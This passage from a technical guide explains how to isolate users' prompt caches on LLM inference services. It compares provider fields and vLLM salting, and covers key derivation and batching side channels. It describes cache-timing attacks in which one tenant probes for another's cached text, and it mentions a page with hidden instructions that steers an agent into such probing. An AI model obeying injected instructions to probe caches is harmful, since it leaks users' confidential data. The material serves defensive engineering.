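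Suppose the intake assistant's 1,000 users work at 40 firms. One workspace per firm fits easily under Anthropic's limit of 1,000. One workspace per user would reach that limit and leave no room for a test environment. The next sign-up would then fail, because Anthropic returns an error when an organization at its limit tries to create another workspace. Workspaces therefore suit business customers who sign contracts and number in the dozens or hundreds, but not a consumer application where thousands of people sign up by themselves.

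AWS ties each workspace on Claude Platform on AWS to a single AWS region, so a developer that serves a firm from both the United States and Europe needs two workspaces for that firm.

The developer can create a workspace through Anthropic's administrative API whenever a firm signs a contract. For this task, AWS provides a policy that lets an automated process create and manage workspaces but not run inference. The application server also needs a table that links each firm to its workspace, and it must identify the firm from the user's login, never from anything the browser sends.

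Anthropic offers two ways to direct a request to the right workspace. The server can hold a separate key for each firm, restricted to that firm's workspace, which means storing and replacing 40 keys. Or it can use one key with access to all 40 workspaces and name the workspace in a header on each request. The single key is easier to manage, but a bug in the workspace lookup can send a request to the wrong firm's workspace without causing an error. The server can catch this by comparing the workspace identifier in each response with the one it expected.

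Splitting the firms also reduces reuse, because each workspace has to cache its own copy of the 4,000-token system prompt. Anthropic offers cache lifetimes of five minutes and one hour, and each hit restarts the lifetime. If the whole application sends one request per minute, a shared cache never expires with either lifetime. If those requests are spread evenly across 40 firms, each firm sends one every 40 minutes, so a five-minute cache expires between requests but a one-hour cache does not. Real interviews come in bursts, so later turns would still benefit from the first, but small firms would often wait longer for their first answer.

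The 40 firms still compete for the same total capacity, because Anthropic lets an administrator set a workspace's rate limits below the organization's but not above them. These lower limits can stop one busy firm from using up everyone's share. When a firm leaves, the developer can archive its workspace, which disables its keys and frees a place under the limit on the number of workspaces. Archiving is permanent, so a returning firm needs a new workspace.

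Inside each workspace, the firm's staff still share a cache. Most firms would accept that, since colleagues often work from the same files. But a firm that represents clients with conflicting interests may have to keep some of its lawyers from learning what others are working on, which requires a boundary narrower than the customer. The developer could create a workspace for each team, but staff move between teams and matters far more often than firms sign or end contracts. The server can account for those moves through a value it sends with each request, provided that the service uses that value to separate cache entries.

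## Telling a partition key from a routing hint or a billing label

Suppose the developer of the intake assistant wants to separate the firms without creating 40 workspaces. The provider's API accepts a field whose name suggests it would do this, such as `user` or `prompt_cache_key`, so the server puts the firm's identifier in that field on every request. The requests succeed, and the usage reports may show that firms no longer hit each other's cache entries. Norvale's lawyers might still be able to probe another firm's conflict checks, because many of these fields were not designed to isolate users.

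An identifier can affect caching in three ways. A partition key is part of the cache lookup, so requests with different values cannot reuse each other's entries. A routing hint influences which machine serves a request, but two requests with different values can still share an entry if they reach the same machine. With a billing label, the provider reports and bills cache hits separately for each value, whether or not it stores the tensors separately. Some identifiers do none of these. OpenAI's safety identifier, for example, helps the company trace abuse, and OpenAI describes no effect on the cache.

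To tell them apart, a developer should look for what the provider promises about requests with *different* values. If k(A) is the value sent with request A, a partition key enforces this rule:

A may reuse an entry left by B only if k(A) = k(B)

Providers usually say that a routing hint makes requests with the same value more likely to reach the same machine and get a cache hit. This doesn't guarantee that requests with different values will miss.

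### Fields that separate cache entries

vLLM's `cache_salt` field accepts a salt, which is a partition key meant to stop anyone from inferring cached content from response times. Weights & Biases' *Prefix caching* describes a field with the same name and effect for W&B Inference, where two requests can share cached work only if both the opening and the salt match. The salt matters more on W&B than elsewhere because the service has no stated default boundary.

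Fireworks calls its partition key `prompt_cache_isolation_key`. It can hold any string, and Fireworks promises that "no sharing will occur between requests with different IDs".

DeepSeek's equivalent is `user_id`. According to DeepSeek's *Rate Limit & Isolation*, this field isolates the KV cache between a customer's own end users "for privacy management". The same value also identifies end users for content safety and affects scheduling, so the developer can't set a different boundary for each purpose. If the intake assistant sends one `user_id` per firm so that colleagues can share a cache, DeepSeek can't tell which employee broke its content rules. Sending one per employee lets DeepSeek identify that person but stops colleagues from sharing a cache.

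The field's exact name matters too. DeepSeek accepts requests in OpenAI's format, which has long had a `user` field, but it promises isolation only for `user_id`. Developers who use OpenAI's software library have to add `user_id` as an extra parameter.

### Fields that only influence routing

Fireworks AI's *Create Completion* lists three similar fields in a row. `user` identifies an end user and helps detect abuse. `prompt_cache_key` sends requests with the same value to the same backend. `prompt_cache_isolation_key` separates cache entries. Only the last is a partition key, but a developer could easily choose one of the others by mistake.

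The Fireworks caching guide adds that `user` also influences routing, as does the `x-session-affinity` header. Under the heading "Resetting or isolating cache state", in the same list as the isolation key, the guide suggests changing either value as one way to stop new traffic from reusing an old cached opening. But this has no effect on routing in a dedicated deployment with a single replica, where all traffic goes to the same cache. For agents that take many turns, Fireworks AI offers another header, `x-multi-turn-session-id`, which also keeps a session on one replica, although its name might suggest that it isolates the session.

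OpenAI's fields have a similar history. Its `user` field once both identified end users for abuse detection and influenced routing. In a developer forum post, *Prompt Cache Routing + the `user` Parameter*, OpenAI explained that it routed requests by organization and a hash of roughly the first 256 tokens, and that the `user` field could group requests better and raise the cache hit rate. OpenAI has since replaced the deprecated field with `safety_identifier` for abuse detection and `prompt_cache_key` for caching, according to its *Create a model response*.

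On models before GPT-5.6, `prompt_cache_key` is a routing hint. OpenAI says keys "influence routing" but do not tie requests to a machine. In *CacheProbe*, a study of cache sharing among customers of the gateway OpenRouter, Fahey (2026) considered giving each user a separate key as a defense. Fahey concluded that this would make sharing less likely but could not rule it out, because the number of machines is finite and two keys can lead to the same one.

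The risk is easy to underestimate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 machines could serve the assistant and that each of the 40 firms' keys leads to one of them at random. The chance that a given firm shares its machine with at least one other firm is:

1 − (99/100)³⁹ ≈ 32%

Two firms on the same machine would tend to stay there while their keys and the load remain the same. Norvale's lawyers would therefore not have to land on the other firm's machine by chance again for every guess. Heavy traffic can send requests to other machines, which may separate two firms or bring them together.

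A service can use both a partition key and a routing hint. Tinfoil runs models in secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor designed to keep even the operator from reading requests. *Architecting secure prompt caching* (Verma and Servan-Schreiber, 2026) explains that Tinfoil derives the cache partition from the customer's identity and a secret held by the customer's software. Its router combines that secret with one of Tinfoil's own to choose a replica. If the router picks the wrong replica, the request takes longer but can't use another partition's cache entries.

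### OpenAI's `prompt_cache_key` from GPT-5.6 onwards

From GPT-5.6 onwards, OpenAI routes requests without help from the developer, and it now describes `prompt_cache_key` as an optional way to keep "separate cache accounting". In its example, a support application gives two customers the keys `support:customer_123` and `support:customer_456` so that their cache accounting stays separate even when their requests begin with the same text.

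OpenAI says this makes each customer's bill easier to explain and helps prevent cache-hit probing. Elsewhere in the guide, it says the key "separates cache reuse between groups of requests". A developer who read only these statements could reasonably conclude that the key is now a partition key.

OpenAI's *Prompt cache diagnostics* describes a tool that compares a request with an earlier response and identifies the change that prevented reuse. One possible reason is a changed `prompt_cache_key`. OpenAI notes that the usage report can show this as a miss "without a physical cache miss". The machine may therefore have found the stored tensors even though the response reports no cached tokens.

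Suppose two firms send the same long document under different keys. If the keys partition the cache, the second firm's request can't reuse the first firm's tensors, so the response reports no cached tokens and takes the normal time. If the keys only separate accounting, the response also reports no cached tokens, but the machine may have reused those tensors and started its answer sooner. Time to first token depends on the computation performed, regardless of what OpenAI bills.

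The key therefore separates the reported counts, but OpenAI doesn't document whether response times can still reveal a hit. It could hide the time difference by recomputing the tensors or delaying the answer, but it doesn't say that it does either. Its statement that the key separates "cache reuse" is hard to take literally, because a changed key would then always cause a physical miss. The statements are consistent if "reuse" means reuse as OpenAI reports and bills it. Neither guide settles the question, and OpenAI does not appear to have clarified it elsewhere. As of August 2026, its API reference still described the key only as a way to improve hit rates.

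The reported count of cached tokens doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI tells developers to use the `cached_tokens` field to measure "actual cache reuse", but the same page describes the usage fields as a measure of "reported cache reuse and billing". A request may also be billed as cached without reusing the cache, because it qualifies for the lower cached price within an entry's minimum lifetime, but OpenAI does not guarantee that it will reuse stored tensors or run faster.

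How much the key protects depends on what end users can see. Separate keys help an application that shows its users token counts or exact costs. If the intake assistant shows neither, Norvale's lawyers can observe only the response time, and OpenAI's documentation doesn't make clear whether separate keys hide differences in it. If OpenAI's machines reuse tensors across keys, Norvale could upload its staff handbook and notice a faster answer even though the response reported no cache hit.

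Separate keys also cost money. Suppose all 40 firms send their first request of the day within half an hour, and the developer has marked the end of the 4,000-token system prompt. On most models from GPT-5.6 onwards, a cache write costs 1.25 times the normal input rate and a read costs a tenth of it. With one shared key, the system prompt is written once and read 39 times, which costs as much as 20,600 ordinary input tokens. With 40 keys, it is written 40 times, which costs as much as 200,000. The developer might pay for all 40 writes even if OpenAI's machines computed the tensors only once. The keys are probably still worth having if the application needs the firms kept apart, but the developer shouldn't describe them to the firms as separate caches.

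### One field name on several services

Many providers copy OpenAI's request format so that developers can switch services without rewriting their code, but a field with the same name may have a different effect at another provider.

Bifrost is a gateway that translates requests between providers' formats. When it forwards a chat request to Fireworks, it renames `prompt_cache_key` to `prompt_cache_isolation_key`, according to Bifrost's *Fireworks*. `prompt_cache_key` is therefore a routing hint when the developer calls Fireworks directly and a partition key when the request goes through Bifrost.

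Adding or removing the gateway can therefore change which requests share a cache. If the intake assistant gives each firm a key and uses Bifrost, the firms have separate caches. If the developer later removes the gateway to save a few milliseconds, every request still works, but the firms may share a cache again. If a developer instead adds the gateway while using a different key for each session, each interview has to process the system prompt from scratch. Bifrost documents the renaming for chat and text completions but not for the newer Responses format, so a developer who uses that format should send Fireworks' own isolation key.

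The French AI company Mistral also has a `prompt_cache_key`, which it says "increases the chance of a cache hit". Mistral recommends using a conversation, session or workflow identifier as the value. A developer who follows this advice sends a unique value for every session, which looks like session isolation to a code reviewer. However, Mistral guarantees nothing about requests with different keys.

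DeepInfra, another hosting service, recommends keys such as "user123-chat456". It says that requests with the same key and model will share a KV cache even if their openings are not identical. The model can't reuse tensors beyond the first difference, since those tensors depend on all the text before them, so DeepInfra may mean that such requests use the same pool of entries. It also says that keys apply within one account, which keeps other customers out. It does not say whether two keys in the same account can lead to the same entry. When a request has no key, DeepInfra caches automatically by matching openings.

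Open Responses, a specification for a common request format, gives yet another definition of the field. Its *Reference Endpoints* describes the field as a key for reading from or writing to the cache. That sounds like a partition key, but a service could follow the format and still use the value only for routing.

A service can also accept a field and do nothing with it. In the forum thread *Prompt Caching Is a Core GPT-5.6 Feature*, a developer reported that Azure accepted and validated OpenAI's new caching options, but the options never produced any cache reads or writes. The complaint was about cost, but an isolation field could fail the same way. A developer would be less likely to notice that failure, because the answers would look normal and the bill would not rise.

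| Service and field | Effect, as documented | Can requests with different values share cached tensors? |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, `cache_salt` | Partition key | No |
| Weights & Biases, `cache_salt` | Partition key | No |
| Fireworks, `prompt_cache_isolation_key` | Partition key | No |
| DeepSeek, `user_id` | Partition key | No |
| Fireworks AI, `user`, `x-session-affinity` or `prompt_cache_key` | Routing hint | Yes, on the same replica |
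| OpenAI, `prompt_cache_key` before GPT-5.6 | Routing hint | Yes, on the same machine |
| OpenAI, `prompt_cache_key` from GPT-5.6 onwards | Accounting separation | Apparently yes, though OpenAI does not explain when |
| Mistral, `prompt_cache_key` | Raises the chance of a hit | Not stated |
| DeepInfra, `prompt_cache_key` | Raises the chance of a hit | Not stated |

### Why developers believe their users are isolated

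No survey appears to measure how many developers mistake a routing hint or a billing label for isolation. The best available evidence is a set of questions on OpenAI's developer forum, in which developers are often unsure what the key does. But the people who posted them had a problem, and most were asking about discounts rather than privacy.

Some developers assume that the key names a piece of stored content. In *Understanding "prompt_cache_keys" in query efficiency*, one had hoped to store an opening once and then send only its key. In *Using same prompt_cache_key in multiple parallel conversations*, another asked whether sharing a key risked "cross contaminating" several conversations. It does not, because the key carries no text between conversations. But someone who thinks a shared key mixes conversations may also think separate keys isolate them.

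Others infer what the key does from the reported cache hits. In the thread *Persistent 0% prompt cache hits on GPT-5.5 with Auckland NZ Cloudflare 520s*, a developer described changing the key after several misses as "salting", vLLM's term for real partitioning. Another participant concluded that a new key "can only serve to break a cache", because each change produced zero hits. In *GPT-5.6 Cache writes and retrieval counter to (lack of) documentation, expectation*, a developer testing GPT-5.6 used a new key as a complete "reset".

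Zero reported hits after a key change could mean that the cache is partitioned, that the request went to a different machine, or that the provider counts hits separately for each key. But requests can also miss the cache when nothing has changed. In *How is prompt_cache_key actually used in API calls?*, one developer sent the same 1,239-token prompt five times without changing anything, and only the fifth request, about two minutes after the first, reported cached tokens. Another developer sent batches of 50 requests and saw hit rates of about 80% on older models, even after the cache had warmed up. At that rate, one request in five would appear isolated from an identical one.

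The word "user" is also ambiguous, as it was in DeepSeek's 2024 promise. DeepSeek's newer documentation distinguishes "API users" from "users on your business side", meaning the customer's own end users. Verma and Servan-Schreiber write that salting gives every user access only to their own cache, but if a request carries no secret from the customer's software, Tinfoil derives the salt from the API key. All of the intake assistant's users would then have the same salt. Tinfoil's software normally creates a secret automatically, but if that software runs on the developer's server, everyone the server handles may well share that secret.

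"Tenant" is just as ambiguous. A cloud company's tenants are its customers, but the developer of the intake assistant uses the word for law firms. Answering a question on Microsoft's forum, *How does Azure OpenAI ensure prompt caching privacy in multitenant environments?*, Devarakonda (2024) wrote that Azure isolates each tenant's data, encrypts it, controls access to it and keeps audit logs. The reply did not mention end users or the Azure subscription, which is the boundary in Microsoft's documentation. A developer with many business customers could read the reply as a promise that those customers are isolated from one another.

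Developers may also mistake a promise about retention for one about isolation. Some OpenAI customers have Zero Data Retention, which limits what the company keeps after a request. On older models that offer a choice, OpenAI keeps these customers' cache entries for at most an hour by default, versus up to 24 hours for others. The shorter lifetime gives a rival less time to probe, but two firms that use the assistant a few minutes apart can still share an entry. Encrypting stored tensors doesn't prevent sharing either. It protects them from someone who steals the storage, but the provider's own machine can still use them to process a rival's request.

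### Prompts that merely happen to differ

Two users may also miss each other's cache entries because their prompts begin differently. No rule enforces this separation, so it lasts only as long as the beginnings differ.

For example, Claude Code sessions in different directories miss each other's cache entries only because their prompts contain local details. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, parallel sessions in the same directory have prompts that start with the same text, so they read each other's cache. Consecutive sessions can too, if the project's branch and recent changes are the same when each one starts.

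Anthropic also lets companies that run many automated agents remove the machine-specific details so that agents on different machines can share a cache. This saves money when all the agents work for one team, but if they work for different customers in the same workspace, it removes the only thing that kept their cache entries apart.

Ordinary cost advice can have the same effect. OpenAI advises developers to put stable instructions first and user-specific content towards the end, and DeepInfra recommends keeping user identifiers out of the cached opening. Suppose the intake assistant's system prompt begins with the name of the firm. The firms' prompts then differ almost from the first token, and a test between two firms finds no shared cache entries. Months later, the developer notices the low hit rate, reads the provider's guide and moves the firm's name below the conversation. This raises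 the hit rate and lowers the bill, but it also allows Norvale's lawyers to test their six names.

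## Choosing a boundary and partitioning the cache

A partition key keeps users apart even if someone later rewords the prompt, because the key is not part of the prompt. Setting one up takes five steps:

1. Decide which people may know what the others have sent, and treat them as one group.
2. Confirm that the service has a real partition key, such as vLLM's `cache_salt`, and not just a routing hint or a billing label.
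3. Compute the group's key on the application server, from a secret and the identity that the login establishes.
4. Attach the key to every request, and refuse to send a request without one.
5. Check with two test accounts that different groups miss each other's entries.

The first step takes the most judgment, and it depends on what a key does inside the engine and what it costs.

### How a salt separates identical prompts

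vLLM looks up cached blocks by their hashes, and each block's hash takes in the hash before it. If a request carries a salt s, the chain becomes:

h₀ = H(s, first B tokens), hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, next B tokens)

vLLM adds the salt only to the first block, so the rule for later blocks stays the same.

This example leaves out the system prompt, counts each word as one token and puts four tokens in a block. Reyes's firm and Norvale's lawyers both send "Check for conflicts with client Dana Reyes and opposing party Norvale Freight". The first request carries salt a and the second carries salt b.

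| Block | Tokens | Hash for Reyes's firm | Hash for Norvale's lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Check for conflicts with | a₀ = H(a, block 0) | b₀ = H(b, block 0) |
| 1 | client Dana Reyes and | a₁ = H(a₀, block 1) | b₁ = H(b₀, block 1) |
| 2 | opposing party Norvale Freight | a₂ = H(a₁, block 2) | b₂ = H(b₁, block 2) |

When the second request arrives, vLLM looks for b₀. The cache holds only a₀, so the model processes all twelve tokens from scratch. The later blocks can't match either, because b₁ is computed from b₀, and b₂ from b₁. A reviewer of the new code asked why it added the salt only to the first block. Its author, dr75 (2025), replied that the chain carries the salt to every other block, so adding it again would not help. If both requests had carried salt a, all three hashes would have matched. The engine never passes the salt to the model, so the salt doesn't affect the answer.

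This works only if different inputs get different hashes. Since version 0.11, vLLM's default has been SHA-256, a cryptographic function for which nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same hash. vLLM also offers xxHash, which is faster but not cryptographic. According to the vLLM project, a collision could leak private information between tenants. A server shared by strangers should therefore keep SHA-256.

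Groups with different salts still keep their blocks in one shared pool of memory. When the pool fills up, vLLM removes the blocks that have gone unused longest, whichever group they belong to. A busy firm can therefore push out a quiet firm's entries. The quiet firm then waits longer for its answers and might work out that the server is busy, but it learns nothing from this about what anyone wrote.

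### Computing the key on the server

The application server can compute the key with HMAC, a standard function that combines a secret with a message so that nobody without the secret can predict the result:

salt = HMAC-SHA-256(K, "firm:" + firm identifier)

K is a random secret that only the server holds, separate from the provider's API key. The server takes the firm identifier from its own login record. The result is 256 bits long. dr75's *Cache Salting for Secure and Flexible Prefix Caching in vLLM* proposes the same length for salts. A firm always gets the same value, even from different copies of the server, so the developer doesn't need to store a key for each firm. The label "firm:" prevents firm 17 and user 17 from getting the same key if the developer later adds keys for individual users.

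Changing K gives every firm a new key at once. The old entries stay in memory until the engine removes them, but no new request can reach them.

Using the firm's name as the key is simpler but can be risky, because some services give certain words a special meaning. T-Systems' *Prefix caching* explains that, for the open-source models this German IT company hosts, a custom `cache_salt` separates requests within a customer's project. The value "org", however, shares the cache across the whole project, and "global" shares it with the company's other customers. A developer who used "global" as the salt for a firm called Global would therefore share that firm's cache with T-Systems' other customers.

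### How a key can fail

A guessable salt does little harm as long as the server sets it. Norvale's lawyers can't choose their own salt, so they gain nothing from knowing that another firm's is "firm-17". However, according to vLLM's *Security*, the engine's API-key check covers only some of its web addresses. `/invocations`, for example, runs the same inference functions without a key. Anyone who can reach the engine over the network could send guesses there with the salt "firm-17". The developer should therefore use an unpredictable salt, which would defeat those guesses. vLLM also recommends a reverse proxy, a server in front of the engine that forwards requests only to approved addresses, and the developer should add one as well.

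End users can create a second route if the application copies fields it doesn't recognize from the browser's request into its own request to the engine. A user who knows another firm's salt could then insert it and probe that firm's entries. The server should therefore overwrite any salt that comes from outside.

A missing key is probably the easiest mistake to make, and it causes no error. On vLLM, all requests without a salt share one pool, and the hashing code treats an empty string as no salt. Suppose the assistant's chat code sends each firm's key, but a developer later adds document uploads. The background program that processes them has no login to identify the firm, so it sends no key. All the firms' uploads then share a pool, and Norvale can test its staff handbook again, even though every chat request carries the right salt.

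T-Systems advises developers to derive the salt in one helper function, so that every part of the application produces the same value. That function should also stop with an error if it has no verified identity. vLLM's developers similarly made their old engine reject any request that carried a salt, because the salt worked only in the new engine and users would otherwise have had no sign that it was being ignored.

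Other services fall back to a narrower pool when the key is missing. T-Systems, like Tinfoil, then separates requests by API key, which keeps out other customers but does not separate the intake assistant's users from each other.

A key can also change too often. If the developer accidentally includes the time or a request number when computing the key, every request gets its own partition and nothing is reused. Tinfoil's *Prompt caching* adds that a new secret for each request does not change what Tinfoil's machines store or for how long.

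### Who should hold the secret

With a server-side key, both the developer and the provider can see which partition a request uses, and either could probe it. This usually doesn't matter, because both can read the prompts anyway.

Tinfoil's enclaves are meant to stop the operator from reading prompts, so probing the cache would reveal information the operator can't otherwise see. Verma and Servan-Schreiber give the example of a customer called Alice. If her API key alone determined her partition, Tinfoil, which has to know the key to bill her, could submit guesses under her identity and time the answers. The enclave therefore determines her partition by combining her verified account with a secret that her software creates and encrypts so that only the enclave can read it. Someone who copied the secret into a different account would still get a different partition.

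The secret that Tinfoil's software creates by default would be the same for everyone an application server handles, so Tinfoil tells developers of multi-user applications to send a stable, distinct value for each user or group with every request. The HMAC value meets this requirement as long as K never reaches Tinfoil.

The developer could go further and keep the secrets on the law firms' own computers. This would achieve little for the intake assistant, because the developer's server assembles every prompt and can already read it. It would help only if the firms encrypted their prompts so that the developer couldn't read them.

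### Organization, firm, user or session

One cache key for the whole organization suits an internal tool. If a company's staff all ask about the same employee handbook, and the company would let them read one another's questions, partitioning the cache between them would only waste computation. The intake assistant needs more than one key because its users work for rival companies.

A key for each customer group suits a team that shares documents. If ten lawyers at one firm ask about the same 20,000-token contract, a firm-wide key lets the engine process it once. Giving each lawyer a separate key would raise the total to 200,000 tokens without adding protection, since all ten may open the contract anyway. A firm-wide key is unsuitable if the firm must keep some of its lawyers away from a matter. The developer can then give each matter its own key and check the firm's list of who works on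 the matter before computing the key.

A separate cache key for each end user suits an application where strangers sign up individually. It fails for a freelance paralegal who works for two opposing firms under one login. The paralegal knows what both firms have sent, but the firms do not. If the paralegal uploads a document for one firm and then for the other, the second upload can be served from the cache. A second firm whose usage report shows cached tokens for each request could then infer that the other side has the same document. Computing the key from both the user and the client firm would prevent this.

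Using a separate key for each session suits agents (programs in which the model takes steps by itself) that read unvetted web pages. A page can contain hidden instructions. If the agent follows them and can also send and time further model requests, the page's author can use it to test guesses about cached text from inside the user's own boundary. Session keys prevent the author from testing guesses about the user's other sessions. They don't protect the current session, because the model already has that session's text in its context and could repeat it. Session keys also waste computation when someone opens many sessions with the same material. Verma and Servan-Schreiber give the example of a coding agent that would have to process a project's instruction file again in each session.

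Since vLLM accepts one salt per request, the developer must pick one unit for the whole prompt. dr75 also proposed a more flexible design with a separate salt for each message. The system prompt would have none, the contract would have the firm's salt and the question would have the lawyer's. Colleagues could then share the cached contract while their questions stayed separate. vLLM adopted the single-salt design in April 2025, and its documentation still describes only that design.

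### What a narrower boundary costs

Suppose each of the assistant's 1,000 users holds five sessions of ten requests. That makes 50,000 requests, all starting with the 4,000-token system prompt. Without caching, the engine would process 200 million system-prompt tokens. With caching, it processes the system prompt once for each key:

computed tokens = 4,000 × number of keys

This assumes perfect reuse, in which entries never expire, memory never runs out and every request reaches a machine that holds the right entry. The costs in the table use T-Systems' prices for the model GLM 5.4, which are €1.40 per million input tokens and 15% of that for cached ones.

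| Boundary | Keys | System-prompt tokens computed | Cost of the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | None | 200,000,000 | €280.00 |
| Session | 5,000 | 20,000,000 | €65.80 |
| End user | 1,000 | 4,000,000 | €46.76 |
| Firm | 40 | 160,000 | €42.19 |
| Organization | 1 | 4,000 | €42.00 |

Even with session keys, the cache avoids 90% of the computation, and separating the 40 firms costs 19 cents more than letting them share a cache. Most of the remaining bill is for reading cached tokens, which the developer pays for under any boundary.

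Narrow boundaries require more computation than this under real traffic. A thousand users can keep a shared entry in the cache all day, but one person's five sessions may fall on five different days. That person's entry would usually expire between sessions, so the engine would compute 20 million tokens under the user boundary, as many as under the session boundary. Long breaks during interviews add still more. Computation also grows under the organization boundary because each machine needs its own copy, but ten machines would still compute only 40,000 tokens in total.

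The table also leaves out the conversation history, which the engine can reuse under all four boundaries because it belongs to a single session. The choice of boundary therefore makes a smaller difference to the total in long conversations.

Pennas and colleagues measured the effect with ten simulated users who sent 100 requests each. When users repeated their own prompts but had no openings in common, separate caches performed about as well as a shared one. When users repeated only each other's prompts, separate caches produced no hits. The researchers' system, CacheSolidarity, lets users share cached text but restricts an opening once a second user has reused it. It achieved up to 70% more reuse than separate caches. This kind of selective sharing also needs a trustworthy user identity, because the system labels each entry with the user who created it. A provider that sees only the developer's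 API key would label all the assistant's users as one. In tests on real prompts, CacheSolidarity left about 4% of the prompts containing private details unprotected. Pennas and colleagues conclude that only full isolation is reliable where security must be absolute.

### Controls that need no partition key

Some services, such as OpenAI's, lack a clear partition key, but developers can still decide which text the provider caches and where each user's text begins to differ.

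The developer can cache only the system prompt, which contains nothing private to any firm. On Anthropic's Messages API, the developer marks the end of the reusable text with a breakpoint, and the service writes a cache entry only there. If the only breakpoint is after the system prompt, all firms can reuse the instructions, but their messages are not cached. A correct guess by Norvale's lawyers would then take as long as a wrong one. This doesn't work with Anthropic's automatic setting, which places the breakpoint at the end of the latest message and so caches what users type.

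OpenAI lets developers add breakpoints from GPT-5.6 onwards, but it keeps placing its own after the latest message unless the developer sets the caching mode to explicit. The system prompt has to go into a developer message, because the separate instructions field can't hold a breakpoint.

The drawback is that the model has to process the conversation again at every turn. If each exchange in an interview adds 300 tokens, ten requests resend:

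300 × (0 + 1 + … + 9) = 13,500 tokens

Across 5,000 sessions, this comes to 67.5 million tokens. Under session keys, which also let the engine reuse the history, it would compute 20 million, less than a third as many. Caching only the system prompt therefore suits single requests, such as conflict checks, better than long interviews.

A second option is to put user-specific text early in the prompt. If it comes first, nothing after it can match another user's prompt, but the model also has to process the system prompt separately for each user. Pennas and colleagues built their separate caches by adding a one-token identifier to the start of each request. NVIDIA recommends an order that requires less processing: the system prompt, a user or session identifier, any retrieved context, and the user's message. Everyone can reuse the cached system prompt, and the cached text diverges at the identifier.

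This separation doesn't depend on a provider's promise about cache keys, because cache reuse always stops at the first difference between two prompts. For an application on OpenAI, the identifier therefore protects against timing attacks more reliably than separate cache keys do. The provider may still store each user's tensors, but other users' requests can't reuse them.

NVIDIA says the identifier should be anonymous and hard to guess, and should change periodically. A 30-token identifier adds 1.5 million tokens over the 50,000 requests. The developer can also use several identifiers to imitate dr75's more flexible design, placing the firm's before a shared contract and the lawyer's before the question. Unlike a salt, an identifier is visible to the model, which may repeat it in an answer. The developer should also leave a comment in the code warning later editors not to move the identifier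 to the end.

The third option is to turn caching off, which NVIDIA suggests for high-risk uses. For the intake assistant, this would mean paying full price for all 200 million tokens and waiting about 1.8 seconds longer for each answer, at the speed Song and colleagues estimated for a large model. T-Systems lets developers turn caching off for individual requests by setting `save_cache` to false, so the developer could turn it off only for conflict checks. Caching stays on if the field is left out. On Anthropic's Messages API, caching is off unless the developer enables it. On OpenAI's newer models, the developer turns it off by choosing explicit mode and setting no breakpoints.

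Providers make different promises about text that the developer keeps out of the cache. T-Systems most clearly promises not to physically store it, saying that "nothing is stored" when `save_cache` is set to false. Anthropic also addresses physical storage, saying that it writes entries only at breakpoints. But it automatically caches the results of some of its own tools, such as web search, and its Managed Agents service always uses caching.

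OpenAI says a request in explicit mode without breakpoints creates no cache writes. For text after the last breakpoint, it mostly describes the benefit as avoiding the write charge, though in one example it says such text "is not written to the cache". OpenAI distinguishes elsewhere between what it bills as cached and what its machines reuse, so a developer whose contracts forbid storage should ask for written confirmation.

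If private text ends up in a shared cache, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets the developer delete it, and on Anthropic's service a rival's correct guess keeps the entry cached for longer. The developer can still cut off access immediately by changing a word near the start of the system prompt, because new requests through the assistant will then not match the old entries.

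## Judging what a shared batch exposes

The engine can process requests from different law firms in the same step, as one batch, even if each firm has its own partition key or caching is turned off. The key controls which stored tensors a request may reuse and has no effect on batching.

### How continuous batching mixes requests

Under static batching, a server collects a group of requests and admits no others until the longest answer is complete. vLLM, SGLang and similar engines use continuous batching instead, which revises the group before every step. As Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, explain, a short request then doesn't have to wait for a long one to finish. A typical engine repeats four actions:

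1. It removes requests whose answers are complete and frees their memory.
2. It reserves room for one more token of each answer still in progress.
3. It fills the remaining room with pieces of waiting prompts, if there is enough memory for their KV cache.
4. It runs the model once over the whole batch and returns each result to the right request.

Suppose an engine processes at most 2,048 tokens per step. One of Norvale's lawyers is receiving the end of an answer when a paralegal at Reyes's firm sends a 4,040-token prompt. The two firms have different keys, and the cache holds no part of the paralegal's prompt.

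| Step | Norvale's request | Reyes's firm's request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generates one token | Processes the first 2,047 prompt tokens |
| 2 | Generates one token | Processes the other 1,993 and generates the first token of the answer |
| 3 | Generates its last token | Generates one token |
| 4 | Complete, so a third firm's request takes its place | Generates one token |

Some services process prompts on one set of machines and generate answers on another. The firms' prompts can then share steps on the first set, and their answers on the second.

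In a conventional model, each answer depends mathematically only on its own request, even when the processor handles several requests in the same step. But the requests compete for the processor's time and memory, which affects speed. The batch can also change how the processor rounds numbers, and a few designs let one request affect the content of another's answer.

### Delays from other users' requests

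Wang, Fan and colleagues measured how much users slow each other down on a vLLM server running an eight-billion-parameter model. When half to three-quarters of the traffic was requests designed to produce extremely long answers, other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token. The gap between later tokens grew by about 7%, because the processor must read the KV cache of every running request at each step.

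Delays become severe when running requests fill the memory. New requests then wait for space, and the engine may interrupt running ones and resume them later. When the researchers deliberately filled the memory, the time to first token rose to between 75 and 742 times normal. They could also estimate how full the memory was from the gaps between tokens in their own answers. Norvale's lawyers could not learn from such an estimate what anyone had written.

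In laboratory tests, researchers have also detected cache hits indirectly, because requests queued behind a hit start sooner. Sun and Xiao tested whether customers of commercial services can observe one another's load. They sent a request with either a very long prompt or a 64-token one, chosen at random, and surrounded it with short requests. They tried to tell from the short requests' response times which prompt they had sent.

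The measure is an advantage ε, defined so that a guess is correct with probability (1 + ε)/2. At ε = 0 the guess is no better than a coin toss, and at ε = 1 it is always correct.

| Service | Advantage from the request's own response time | Advantage from a short request sent just after it, 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.997 | 0.019 |
| OpenAI | 0.793 | 0.037 |
| Gemini | 0.992 | 0.035 |

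Even the highest upper bound, OpenAI's, corresponds to guessing correctly less than 52% of the time. Sun and Xiao tested one small, fast model from each company, so the result may not hold for every model. It also may not hold for a dedicated deployment with a single copy of the model, where every request joins the same queue.

Engineers can limit the delays directly. *Token Latency Fairness* (2026) describes FairInference, a research system that keeps each token's delay within a fixed amount of what it would be if the user had the machine alone. This performance isolation controls how long users wait, but their requests still share the machine.

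### Scheduling limits and batch placement

DeepSeek offers "scheduling isolation" through `user_id`, the same field that partitions its cache. It describes this isolation only as limits on how many requests can be in progress at once and doesn't mention separate batches, though the name could suggest them.

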